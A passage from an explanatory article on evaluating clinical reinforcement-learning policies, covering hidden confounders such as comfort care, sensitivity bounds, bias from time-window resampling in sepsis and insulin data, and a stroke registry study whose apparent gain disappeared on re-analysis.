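Ren and Liao judged the models by the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guidelines, which recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation and adjusting vasopressors to keep blood pressure on target. High lactate with adequate blood pressure is therefore not clearly a reason to give more vasopressor. The audit also combined fluid and vasopressor into one number, so the 15% drop does not show which of them fell, although Ren and Liao attribute it to vasopressors in their abstract. A policy that improved on the guidelines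 could also fail the audit. Ren and Liao treat the audit as a safety screen and say that models which pass still need prospective testing.

The audit found that two models with similar estimated values can respond to an important measurement in opposite ways. This difference would be worth investigating before anyone used either model, even if comfort care were not the reason for it.

### Finding the reason in doctors' notes

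Ji and colleagues, who found the bypass patient described earlier, had a clinician compare the AI Clinician's recommendations with patients' full notes. They selected some patients in states where the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, and others who had died although the model predicted that they would survive. To find the second group, they simulated five courses of treatment for each patient and compared the results with what had happened.

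One patient in the second group had collapsed and was in intensive care with pneumonia and fluid around his lung. He survived in all five simulations, two of which ended within the first four hours. According to his notes, he had a large lung tumour. His doctors drained the fluid and gradually reduced his vasopressors, but the tumour remained. He, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. He moved to comfort care 12 days after the end of his recorded trajectory and died soon afterwards.

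In the data, his death counted as a reward of −100 for the treatment he received in his first days. The exclusion rule did not apply because he died long after the 24-hour limit. Ji and colleagues suggest adding information such as lung cancer and recent surgery to the patient's state. They also question whether survival is the right reward when doctors may already know that the goal is comfort.

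This kind of review takes little effort and can identify a specific missing variable. But Ji and colleagues describe only two patients, both chosen because the model's output looked suspicious, so we can't tell from their review how common such cases are. This kind of review also works only if someone wrote the reason down.

### Why standard checks still pass

When clinicians don't record the reason for a treatment, the usual checks on importance weights can't reveal the resulting bias. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves this for a common check, which requires the weights to average 1.

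In the earlier example, 100 patients had identical records, but 50 of them looked gravely ill at the bedside. Doctors gave the low dose to 50 of the 100, so its estimated probability is 0.5. To evaluate a policy of always giving the low dose, importance sampling gives the patients who received it a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0. The average weight is exactly 1, as it should be, but the estimated survival is 72% and the true value is 60%. Checking covariate balance would not reveal the error either, since the recorded measurements are the same in both groups.

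Jeunen and London's own example involves online recommendations. One item pleases 70% of all users, while a niche item pleases everyone in a minority and nobody else. Suppose the minority is 40% of users and the existing system picks the better item for each user 90% of the time. The niche item then succeeds in 86% of its recorded recommendations because most of them went to that minority, but it would succeed only 40% of the time if everyone received it. In simulations with two million records, reweighting without the user's type selected the wrong item unless the original recommendations were close to random.

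### How strong a hidden reason would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder must be to overturn a result. Researchers assume a limit on its strength and calculate the best and worst values consistent with the records under that limit. They raise the limit until the conclusion no longer holds.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) sets this limit on the odds of treatment, which are the probability that doctors give a treatment divided by the probability that they do not. The true odds, given everything the doctor knew, may differ from the odds estimated from the records by a factor of at most Γ (gamma).

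If the recorded probability is 0.5, the odds are 1. With Γ = 2, the true odds lie between 1/2 and 2, so the true probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3. For a policy that always gives the treatment, the weight is one divided by the true probability, so it can be anywhere from 1.5 to 3. The recorded probability gives a weight of 2.

In the example, 36 of the 50 patients who received the low dose survived and 14 died. With Γ = 2, the worst case is as follows.

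1. Give each patient who died the largest possible weight. This adds up to 14 × 3 = 42.
2. The weights must total 100, because the policy would treat all 100 patients. This leaves 58 for the survivors, or about 1.6 each, which is within the limits.
3. The lowest possible survival rate is therefore 58%.

Giving the patients who died the smallest weight, 1.5, yields the highest possible survival rate, 79%. Under the doctors' actual decisions, 60% of patients survived, so at Γ = 2 the low dose may be no better than current practice. Its apparent 12-point advantage could disappear once Γ reaches about 1.86, which allows the true probability of the low dose to vary between 0.35 and 0.65. In the example, this probability was 0.2 for patients who looked gravely ill and 0.8 for the others, a factor of 4. A doctor who knew how much a patient's appearance affected the dose would have good reason to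 reject the result.

The records cannot determine Γ, so someone has to judge which values are plausible. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) suggests using recorded variables for comparison. For instance, if leaving lactate out of the behaviour model changes the odds of treatment by a factor of up to 1.5, an unrecorded variable as important as lactate could plausibly do the same.

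### What happens over 18 decisions

The limits multiply over a stay, just as the weights do. If a patient received the recommended treatment at all 18 steps, each with a recorded probability of 0.5, the weight could be as low as 1.5¹⁸, or about 1,500, or as high as 3¹⁸, or about 387 million. One death with the highest weight would count as much as 2¹⁸, or 262,144, survivors with the lowest, so the worst case provides almost no information about the policy.

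Small biases can grow this quickly. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* gives an example in which treatment has no effect and half of all patients do well. Because of a hidden factor, patients who will do well receive a drug with probability 59% at each step, and the others with probability 41%. After one step, 59% of the treated patients do well. Among patients who received the drug 18 times in a row, those who do well outnumber the others by 512 to 1. Always giving the drug therefore seems to succeed 99.8% of the time and never giving it 0.2%, although the true figure for both is 50%.

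### Limiting the hidden reason to one decision

To get useful bounds, Namkoong and colleagues assume that the hidden factor affects only one decision, at a known time. Their main example is the first decision about antibiotics in sepsis. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis and therefore the antibiotics, and emergency patients often have no earlier records at the hospital. They assume that after this decision, the medical team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

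They define Γ by comparing two patients with the same records but different hidden factors, so their values are not directly comparable with Kallus and Zhou's. If the recorded probability is 0.5, true probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 give Γ = 4 on their scale and Γ = 2 on Kallus and Zhou's.

A simple lower bound divides the weight of every positive return by Γ and multiplies the weight of every negative return by Γ. Namkoong and colleagues derive a tighter one. They use the recorded outcomes for patients who received the treatment in question at the confounded decision. For the other patients, they estimate the outcome under that treatment using a pessimistic regression, which weights results below the prediction Γ times as much as results above it. Ordinary importance weights account for the other decisions.

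They tested the method on simulations of sepsis patients, with the same vital signs and treatments as Tang and Wiens's simulator, and of children with autism who speak very little. The autism simulation has two decisions. The policy starts with language therapy, then adds a speech-generating device if progress is slow. The table shows how large Γ could be before the results no longer clearly favored the better policy.

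| Simulation | Γ used to create the data | Limit with the new method | Limit with the simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, antibiotics at the start | 5 | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Autism, therapy and then a device if needed | 1 (no confounding) | 2.78 | 1.32 |

In another version of the autism simulation, the policy that started with therapy was worse than giving every child the device from the start, but ordinary off-policy evaluation ranked it higher. The new bounds correctly showed that a hidden factor with Γ = 2 could explain this apparent advantage.

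These simulations were designed to meet the one-decision assumption, but comfort care generally violates it. Doctors and families may choose comfort care at any point in a stay, and the choice affects every later dose. The method also needs overlap. Namkoong and colleagues found estimation difficult beyond about 10 steps, and they note that even two to five confounded decisions would require a new approach.

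### Bounds for longer treatment

Kallus and Zhou compare how often each policy would visit each state in the long run, which avoids multiplying weights over a whole trajectory. They allow a hidden factor to influence every decision but assume that earlier treatment does not affect it, which they call memoryless confounding. A patient's socio-economic status at the start would satisfy this assumption, as would a factor that changes at random at each step. Their method searches for the lowest and highest average reward among all weights consistent with Γ and the recorded movements between states.

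They tested it on a random walk between two states and on a nine-square grid with hidden wind, but not on patient data. In the random walk, the bounds at Γ = 3 contained the true value in every version they tried.

The method does not suit intensive care well. It assumes that the process continues indefinitely, but a stay ends in discharge or death. It also assumes that unrecorded reasons for treatment are memoryless, but a decision to begin comfort care often depends on how the patient responded to earlier treatment. The method would be better suited to long-term treatment of a chronic illness. Kallus and Zhou recommend using such bounds to guide further investigation, data collection or a randomised trial, not to replace them.

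Bruns-Smith and Zhou apply a similar limit to fitted Q-evaluation, which can handle stays of fixed length and many measurements. At each step, their regression estimates a pessimistic average of the possible results. With a recorded probability of 0.5 and Γ = 2, each result in the worst third counts twice as much as each of the others. In the low-dose example, this again gives a survival rate of 58%.

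Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied their method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Comparing the pessimistic values with ordinary ones can show which conclusions depend most on there being no hidden confounder. But they also assume that the hidden factor is memoryless, so their bounds may not cover comfort care either.

### Using other variables and other hospitals

Some methods use additional variables to try to estimate the true value. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden factor. In its simulated nine-hour intensive-care episode, doctors treat high-risk patients more aggressively, but the data do not include the risk. The corrected model had a consistently smaller prediction error from the second time step on.

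*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) addresses the further problem that a policy learned in one hospital may not suit another hospital's patients. It combines proxies with instruments. An instrument changes which treatment patients receive but has no other effect on the outcome and no connection with the hidden factor. A temporary drug shortage might qualify, in which case researchers could estimate the drug's effect from the differences in treatment that the shortage caused.

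They also combine data from different places. Suppose a drug raises survival by 20 percentage points in patients with kidney disease and has no effect in others. A shortage at hospital A made it possible to measure these effects. There, 80% of patients have kidney disease, so the average benefit is 16 points. Hospital B has no usable instrument, but its patients resemble those of the hospital that wants to use the policy. At hospital B, 30% of patients have kidney disease, so the expected benefit is 6 points. Calculating this requires data from both hospitals.

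In a simulation with five decisions and 32,000 trajectories from each source, the full method learned a policy whose value was 0.005 below the best possible. Without the instrument, the shortfall stayed near 0.055 no matter how many trajectories the researchers added. Pooling the data without adjustment gave a shortfall near 0.44.

Liao and colleagues cite comfort care as a reason for their work, but all their experiments use simulated data with valid instruments. An intensive-care study would need an instrument for every decision in the stay. Even a drug shortage might not be a valid instrument, because it could coincide with a crowded ward where patients receive worse care in other ways.

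## Time windows that put treatment before its cause

Even when a hospital's database contains the reason for a treatment, with the exact time, researchers can lose that information when they prepare the data. For example, a nurse may chart a blood pressure of 55 mmHg at 8:30 and start a vasopressor at 8:45. If a program receives only one average for the whole morning, its data won't show that the pressure fell that low or that the low reading came before the drug.

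Most studies prepare their data this way. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Only three had tested their policies in a trial on patients. In 43 of the 50, the researchers had converted the records to equal time intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregularly spaced visits as evenly spaced, and one modelled the actual intervals.

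### How four hours become one decision

Hospital staff take measurements and give treatment as the patient's condition or their own workload requires, so entries in the record may be minutes apart in a crisis and hours apart on a quiet night. The usual formulas of reinforcement learning need a sequence of numbered steps, so researchers cut each stay into windows of equal length and summarise each one. They average the measurements, total the fluids and take the maximum or average dose of vasopressors. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that nearly all sepsis studies use four-hour windows, a choice they trace to the AI Clinician.

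The following table shows one patient's morning. Before 8:00, her mean arterial pressure had been steady at 75 mmHg and she had received no vasopressor.

| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | 55 | |
| 8:45 | | Vasopressor started |
| 9:30 | 67 | Vasopressor running |
| 10:30 | 76 | Vasopressor running |
| 11:30 | 78 | Vasopressor running |

Her average pressure between 8:00 and 12:00 is 69 mmHg, above the guideline treatment threshold of 65 mmHg. If a program takes both the state and the action from this window, it learns that her doctors gave her a vasopressor at a pressure of 69. If it uses the last reading as the state, the pressure is 78. Both states include readings that the drug had already raised. Including information from after the decision in the state is called *look-ahead bias*. No policy could use such a state on a ward, because the later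 readings are not available at 8:45.

### When the state already contains the drug's effect

Frost and colleagues report that *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed a significant risk of look-ahead bias when state and treatment come from the same time window.

A useful drug can look harmful, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 patients have a blood pressure of 55 mmHg throughout one window, and doctors start all of them on a vasopressor as the next window begins. The drug works in 80 patients, raising their average pressure in the new window to 70 mmHg, and 72 of them survive. In the other 20, the pressure stays at 55, and 6 survive. Another 10 patients, also at 55, receive no vasopressor. Their pressure does not change, and 5 survive.

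| How the program pairs state and treatment | Survival at 55 mmHg with vasopressor | Survival at 55 mmHg without vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same window | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| State from the window before the treatment | 78 of 100 (78%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

With same-window pairing, patients who responded to the drug no longer count as having a pressure of 55. Only those who did not respond remain in that group, so the program learns to withhold the drug from patients who need it.

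Held-out records prepared in the same way contain the same error, because the patients on vasopressors with an average blood pressure of 55 are mostly those in whom the drug failed.

Tang and colleagues recommend fixing this by shifting the data by one step, so that each treatment is paired with the state from the window before it. This gives the right answer in the example above because the doctors acted exactly at the boundary between two windows, on information from the earlier one.

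### How the shift can reverse cause and effect

The woman in the first table received a vasopressor 15 minutes after her blood pressure fell, within the same time window. Shifting the data pairs the vasopressor with her average pressure from 4:00 to 8:00, when it was normal, and makes the average that includes the fall look like the result of the treatment. Suppose her average from 12:00 to 16:00 is 76 mmHg.

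| Version of events | Pressure before the drug | Pressure after the drug | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual readings | 55 | 78 | +23 |
| State and treatment from the same window | 69 | 76 | +7 |
| State from the window before the treatment | 75 | 69 | −6 |

In the shifted records, doctors appear to have given a vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was normal and then fell. Same-window pairing gets the direction of cause and effect right in this case but allows look-ahead bias. When measurements and treatments alternate within a window, neither way of pairing averages can recover the order of events.

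An earlier version of Frost and colleagues' work, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), illustrates the problem with a simulated diabetic patient. The patient eats, and insulin then increases sharply. Once the data are averaged over two-hour windows and shifted, the insulin increase appears to come before the meal.

To see how often such reversals could occur in real records, Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV receiving continuous insulin infusions. They found 39,342 high glucose readings (above 10 mmol/L) that were followed within four hours by a higher insulin rate, with a median delay of 14 minutes. They also found 2,049 low readings (below 3.9 mmol/L) that were followed by a lower rate or a stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

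More than 70% of these pairs fell within a single window, so shifting the data would reverse their order. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose with window length. This is unsurprising because the delays are short. If windows begin at arbitrary times, a reading and a response 14 minutes later have a 77% chance (1 − 14/60) of sharing a one-hour window and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour window. Windows would have to be about 16 minutes long to reduce that chance to 10%.

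Averaging also hid many episodes of high or low glucose and merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

The count of reversed pairs somewhat overstates the damage, because a new insulin rate often lasts into the next window. There, the shifted records correctly place the high glucose before the higher rate. A program therefore learns from both reversed and correct pairs, and the count does not measure which kind influences the policy more.

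### How averaging creates a hidden confounder

The reading of 55 mmHg influenced the decision to treat and is also related to the patient's chance of survival. Once averaging removes the reading, it acts as a hidden confounder, even though the hospital recorded it correctly. Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020) point out in *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation* that the assumption of no hidden confounder can hold at the finest time scale but fail in wider windows made from the same data.

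Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, isolated this effect in a simulation of a spring that an action can push. They made the action more likely when recent measurements were low, much as doctors treat low blood pressure. They averaged the measurements over windows of different lengths but kept the exact time of every action. With windows of 20 or 25 steps, the fitted models estimated the opposite of the action's true effect. When actions did not depend on earlier measurements, the estimates were accurate at every window length. A model that used the original measurement times was accurate in both cases.

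More data can't recover the information lost by averaging. Suppose 200 patients each had an average blood pressure of 69 mmHg in the previous window. In 100 of them the pressure was falling from 78 to 60, and in the other 100 it was rising from 60 to 78. Doctors gave a vasopressor to 90 patients with falling pressure and 10 with rising pressure. The averaged records show only that 100 patients received the drug and 50 of them survived.

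If all 10 treated patients with rising pressure survived, then 40 of the 90 with falling pressure also survived. Giving everyone the drug would then save 100% of patients with rising pressure and 44% of those with falling pressure, or 72% overall. If none of the 10 survived, then 50 of the 90 did, and giving everyone the drug would save only 28% overall. The averaged records would be the same in both cases, even with a million patients.

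Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider records that merge several patient histories. They prove that, for a single decision, such data determine a policy's value for every possible pattern of outcomes only if all the merged histories have the same importance weight for each action the policy might take. In the example, a policy of treating everyone gives treated patients a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if their pressure was falling and 1/0.1, or 10, if it was rising. The average does not show which weight applies.

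### A simulated trial of insulin policies

Frost and colleagues next tested whether these distortions lead to worse treatment. They used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before trials of automated insulin systems. They used 18 of the 30 virtual patients for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test.

Each simulated episode lasted up to 48 hours and advanced in ten-minute steps. The policy received the patient's glucose level, current insulin rate, recent carbohydrate intake and the time of day, and set a new insulin rate. The reward was positive when glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL and negative otherwise. If glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL, the episode ended with a large penalty.

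A program that had learned by trial and error acted as the clinician. To leave room for improvement, the researchers used a version from partway through its training, when it had reached 70–80% of its best performance. It made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours and kept the insulin rate constant between them. The resulting dataset had ten million steps, equivalent to almost 35,000 full episodes.

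Frost and colleagues prepared this dataset in four ways. One version kept the original decision times, and another treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision. The other two used two-hour and four-hour windows, shifted to avoid look-ahead bias. They trained policies on each version with conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and plain imitation, repeating the training 50 times, and then used the policies to treat the test patients. The table shows the results for the two Q-learning methods.

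| Training data | Treatment of the simulated patients | Prediction by fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | Much better than the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Every ten-minute step as a decision | No better than the clinician, except for small gains with implicit Q-learning | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No better than the clinician | Much too high |
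| Four-hour windows | Worse than the clinician | Much too high |

Policies trained on four-hour windows scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original decision times. Imitation learning on windowed data did especially badly, letting glucose reach the extreme limits in nearly every episode. Frost and colleagues found similar drops in performance from resampling in a simple game where the player crosses a grid without stepping into lava.

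### How the retrospective score hid the failure

Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that the policies trained on windowed data would achieve returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they actually did. The main text describes this range as the predicted improvement over the simulated clinician, but these policies at best matched the clinician. A research team with only the windowed records would have concluded that it had a much better treatment.

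The evaluation started from the first states of patients whom the policies had never treated, so memorising patients can't explain the error. But its model of long-term reward was learned from the windowed training data. If averaging moves an insulin increase to before a meal in those data and so makes it look beneficial, the policy learns to give that increase and fitted Q-evaluation assigns it a high value.

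The ten-minute version's policies were mostly disappointing too, but fitted Q-evaluation predicted their performance fairly well. That version changed how often the program seemed to make decisions but did not move any glucose value or insulin rate. This suggests that averaging caused most of the error in the scores, and that a policy can fail for other reasons that the evaluation does detect.

### What randomly timed decisions leave out

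In the simulator, the time until the next decision did not depend on the patient's condition. Real staff took a median of 8 minutes to react to low glucose, whereas a simulated patient with dangerously low glucose might wait two hours. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that this timing is unrealistic, but they chose it to keep the uncertainty about the next decision the same for every window length.

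Fast reactions put more readings and the responses to them in the same window, so reversed order may be more common in hospitals than in the simulator. Frequent decisions are also a sign that a patient is unstable. A policy trained on real decision times could use this information, or it could mistake the effects of severe illness for those of frequent dose changes.

The test also put four-hour windows at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to reversed order. Decisions came every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged three or four of them. In the final test, policies had to decide either at random intervals of up to two hours or every ten minutes. No test let a policy trained on four-hour windows decide every four hours, as its training data implied. The 60% loss therefore combines the effects of reversed order, lost detail and mismatched timing, which the experiment can't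 separate. The experiment also didn't include same-window pairing, so it doesn't show whether the shift does more good than harm.

The simulated data were unusually favourable to policies that use natural decision times because they were plentiful, contained no charting errors, and described patients with only a few measurements. Frost and colleagues suggest that a state with so few measurements may also be more sensitive to averaging than a hospital record with dozens. The finding that windowed data can produce a harmful policy with an excellent score is convincing, but the size of the loss may be different in intensive care.

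### Keeping the natural decision times

The alternative that Frost and colleagues recommend is a *semi-Markov decision process*, which allows the time between decisions to vary. The state describes the patient just before a decision, and the action lasts until the next one. If k time steps pass in between, the reward for the decision is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

and the target for fitted Q-evaluation becomes

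target = R + γᵏ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), with the sum over all actions a′

With k = 1 this is the ordinary formula. Suppose each step lasts ten minutes, γ is 0.99, and a patient stays on one insulin rate for half an hour, with rewards of 5, 4 and 3. Then R = 5 + 0.99 × 4 + 0.99² × 3, which is about 11.9. If the next state has a value of 100, it contributes 0.99³ × 100, or 97.0, and the target is 108.9. If the next decision came after two hours instead, the same value would contribute only 88.6. An ordinary model that numbers the decisions would multiply that value by 0.99 in both cases.

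Ending each state at the moment of decision puts events in the right order, which the formula alone doesn't do. The woman with sepsis then has a pressure of 55 when her vasopressor starts and 67 only afterwards. Frost and colleagues set γ to 1 in their fitted Q-evaluation, which removes the discount, and the scores for the original decision times were still fairly accurate.

Fatemi, Wu and colleagues had already adapted three common algorithms in this way in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022). In test environments with variable timing, only the adapted versions learned the optimal policy. The researchers report similar results for records of patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, but nobody knows the optimal policy for real patients.

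A compromise is to keep windows but end them early when a treatment occurs. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, did this with one-hour windows, moving measurements taken after the treatment to the next window. In the example, the state would include the reading of 55 but none of the readings that followed the drug. The gaps between decisions can then be unequal, which the ordinary target does not account for.

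Natural decision times are harder to find in hospital records than in a simulator. The simulated dataset marks every decision, including those that left the insulin rate almost unchanged. Hospital charts usually show when a dose changed, but not when a doctor considered a change and decided against it. A model built only from dose changes would leave out many decisions to keep the dose the same.

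The charted times must also be accurate. In the vancomycin study described earlier, 90% of doses began within 15 minutes of the documented time. For an infusion that staff adjust a median of 14 minutes after a glucose reading, a 15-minute error could reverse the recorded order of the reading and the adjustment, even in unprocessed records.

### Whether shorter windows are better

Researchers who keep fixed windows could shorten them. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues complained that four-hour steps can miss rapid changes in blood pressure. Lu and colleagues explain that shorter windows would be better with unlimited data, because the state would be closer to what doctors knew when they acted and the policy could respond sooner. But with limited data, the extra flexibility can make the learned policy unstable.

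Shorter windows also make evaluation harder, because importance weights multiply at every step and an 80-hour record contains 80 one-hour steps but only 10 eight-hour steps. Treatment often continues unchanged from hour to hour, which reduces this effect.

Adams and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying treatments that start once and then continue, such as antibiotics. For these treatments, changing the window length doesn't change which patients followed a given rule, but for policies that adjust doses repeatedly, it changes both the actions and which patients match the policy.

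Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They defined fluid doses per hour to make the levels comparable. They also converted each policy's recommendations to the other window lengths, which let them score all four policies on the same test data. Every version took the state from the window before the treatment.

The table gives their weighted importance sampling scores for policies trained with a fixed estimate of doctors' behaviour. A score of 100 would mean that every patient survived, and the doctors scored 94.09.

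| Window length in test data | Trained on 1-hour windows | Trained on 2-hour windows | Trained on 4-hour windows | Trained on 8-hour windows | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 96.26 | 97.58 | 93.33 | 26–50 |
| 2 hours | 93.48 | 95.16 | 91.35 | 91.80 | 45–81 |
| 4 hours | 94.87 | 94.87 | 94.92 | 94.37 | 144–163 |
| 8 hours | 94.12 | 94.13 | 92.66 | 94.06 | 306–341 |

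Sun and Tang conclude that policies trained on one-hour and two-hour windows performed best and most consistently overall, but the evidence for this is weak. On four-hour test data, all the scores differ by at most 0.6 points, while each confidence interval is about four points wide. A policy trained on four-hour windows has the highest score in the table, 97.58, but its effective sample size is only 26 out of roughly 2,750 test patients. When Sun and Tang estimated doctors' behaviour with a neural network during training, the ranking changed, and the effective sample size was often much lower.

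Testing each policy on several window lengths is stricter than testing it only on the length it was trained on, but all four test sets were made with the same averaging and the same one-step shift. In any of them, a vasopressor started 15 minutes after a fall in blood pressure could appear to come before the fall.

Shorter windows can even make a single reversal look worse. With four-hour windows, the woman's vasopressor would seem to lower her pressure from 75 to 69 mmHg. With one-hour windows, it would seem to lower it from 75 to 55. The next hour would correctly show her pressure rising from 55 to 67 while the drug was running, a rise that four-hour windows lose, but the false decision before it would still be in the data.

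## An apparent gain in stroke treatment that faded on re-analysis

Drug treatment after a stroke can be modelled with as few as two decisions, which avoids the long products of weights that make intensive-care policies hard to score. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, learned such a policy from a Korean registry. The policy seemed slightly but significantly better than the doctors, but the advantage disappeared when Rhee subtracted each patient's expected outcome from the reward. Rhee concludes that the original reward had let stroke severity affect the score, and that this effect looked like a benefit of treatment. The disappearance is a good reason to distrust the gain, but Rhee's explanation conflicts with simple algebra.

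### Two decisions and a disability score

In an ischaemic stroke, a blocked artery cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. Afterwards, doctors prescribe drugs to prevent another stroke. Antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants hinder clotting in different ways, and statins lower cholesterol.

Rhee sorted prescriptions into six strategies: two antiplatelet drugs (59% of patients), an anticoagulant with a statin (16%), an antiplatelet drug with a statin (15%), none of these drugs (6%), an anticoagulant alone (2.5%) and one antiplatelet drug alone (1.7%). The main analysis covers 44,894 patients from 20 hospitals, all admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. Each patient has one treatment decision in the acute phase and another at discharge, and the state consists of 421 variables.

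The second decision adds little, because 98.3% of those variables hardly change between the two steps. The only new clinical information is a stroke severity score taken after 24 hours, which about 80% of records lack. The learned policy recommended the same strategy at both steps for 73% of patients.

The main part of the reward comes from the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which rates disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard version divides the score by six and makes it negative, then subtracts another 0.3 for death or adds 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. A patient with a score of 3 therefore contributes −0.5, and one who dies contributes −1.3. A smaller reward at the first step depends on the change in stroke severity over 24 hours and is zero when that change is missing.

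A single point on the scale matters to an individual patient. *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* (Mishra, Sudheer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moving from 3 (moderately disabled) to 2 (slightly disabled), which makes it noticeably easier to live independently. The gains in this study are averages over all patients and are much smaller than one point. If we ignore the discount and the extra terms, a gain of 0.01 means that about 6 patients in 100 end up one point better.

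### How the gain appeared and disappeared

Rhee first compared five families of algorithms (conservative Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, a transformer and plain imitation of doctors) on a larger group that included earlier admissions. None clearly beat the doctors. Rhee then used only conservative Q-learning on the newer admissions and tested 14 reward designs. The argument relies on six of these. A seventh combination, in the fourth row below, helps separate the effects of their parts.

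Each estimate is the policy's value minus the doctors' value under fitted Q-evaluation, averaged over 15 runs.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Prognosis subtracted from the final reward | 0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 | 0.132 |
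| Prognosis subtracted from the final reward, with the worsening penalty unchanged | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 | |
| Prognosis subtracted from both | 0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 | 0.291 |
| One-year disability | 0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 | 0.001 |
| One-year disability, prognosis subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 | 0.843 |

The penalty subtracts 0.2 from the reward if a patient's severity score worsens by at least four points within 72 hours. The result looked like strong evidence for the policy when the reward included this penalty.

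To remove the effect of prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's Rankin score from 743 variables that did not include treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation in scores. The new reward is the predicted score minus the actual score, divided by six. For example, a patient with a severe stroke who has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3 would get −0.5 under the old reward but +0.17 under the new one, because she did better than expected. A second model did the same for the risk of early worsening.

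The one-year results cover 35,744 patients and follow the same pattern. Rhee calls the cause "reward-embedded confounding", in which sicker patients get more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, and a reward based on the raw outcome makes this correlation look like a benefit.

### Why so much depended on one method

Rhee had no good alternative to fitted Q-evaluation. The reweighted data had an effective sample size of 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, even though each patient had only two decisions. The learned policy often chose an anticoagulant alone, which doctors rarely did. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. For a weight to be that large over two steps, the behaviour model must have assigned a probability below 1 in 30 million to at least one treatment that a doctor actually chose, so the model was probably badly wrong about some patients.

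A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055 under the standard reward, eight times the apparent gain. After the subtraction, the difference was 0.007, which is within Rhee's limit of 0.02 for agreement but still twice the remaining gain.

The algorithms' estimates of their own policies' value were worse. Over about 450 training runs, their estimated gains were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q-evaluation. Tang and Wiens had found in simulation that such estimates are poor guides to a policy's quality, and these results show how far off they can be on real records.

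### What the E-value measures

Rhee also calculated an E-value for each gain, a measure that VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced for studies without randomisation. It gives the minimum strength that a hidden confounder would need in order to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In one of their examples, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as infants fed only breast milk. The E-value is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9), or about 7.3. An unrecorded factor such as smoking could explain the whole association if its risk ratios with formula feeding and with death were both 7.3, after accounting for everything the study had already adjusted for. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

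A very weak hidden confounder could explain the gain of 0.0101. Rhee's E-value of 18.37 suggests that only a very strong one could, but it depends on an unusual conversion. An E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, so Rhee divided the gain in average reward by its standard error and took the exponential, which gives 9.4. VanderWeele and Ding instead divide by the standard deviation of the outcome, multiply by 0.91 and then take the exponential. Rankin scores in the registry have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 on the reward scale. The gain is then 0.036 standard deviations, which gives a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2.

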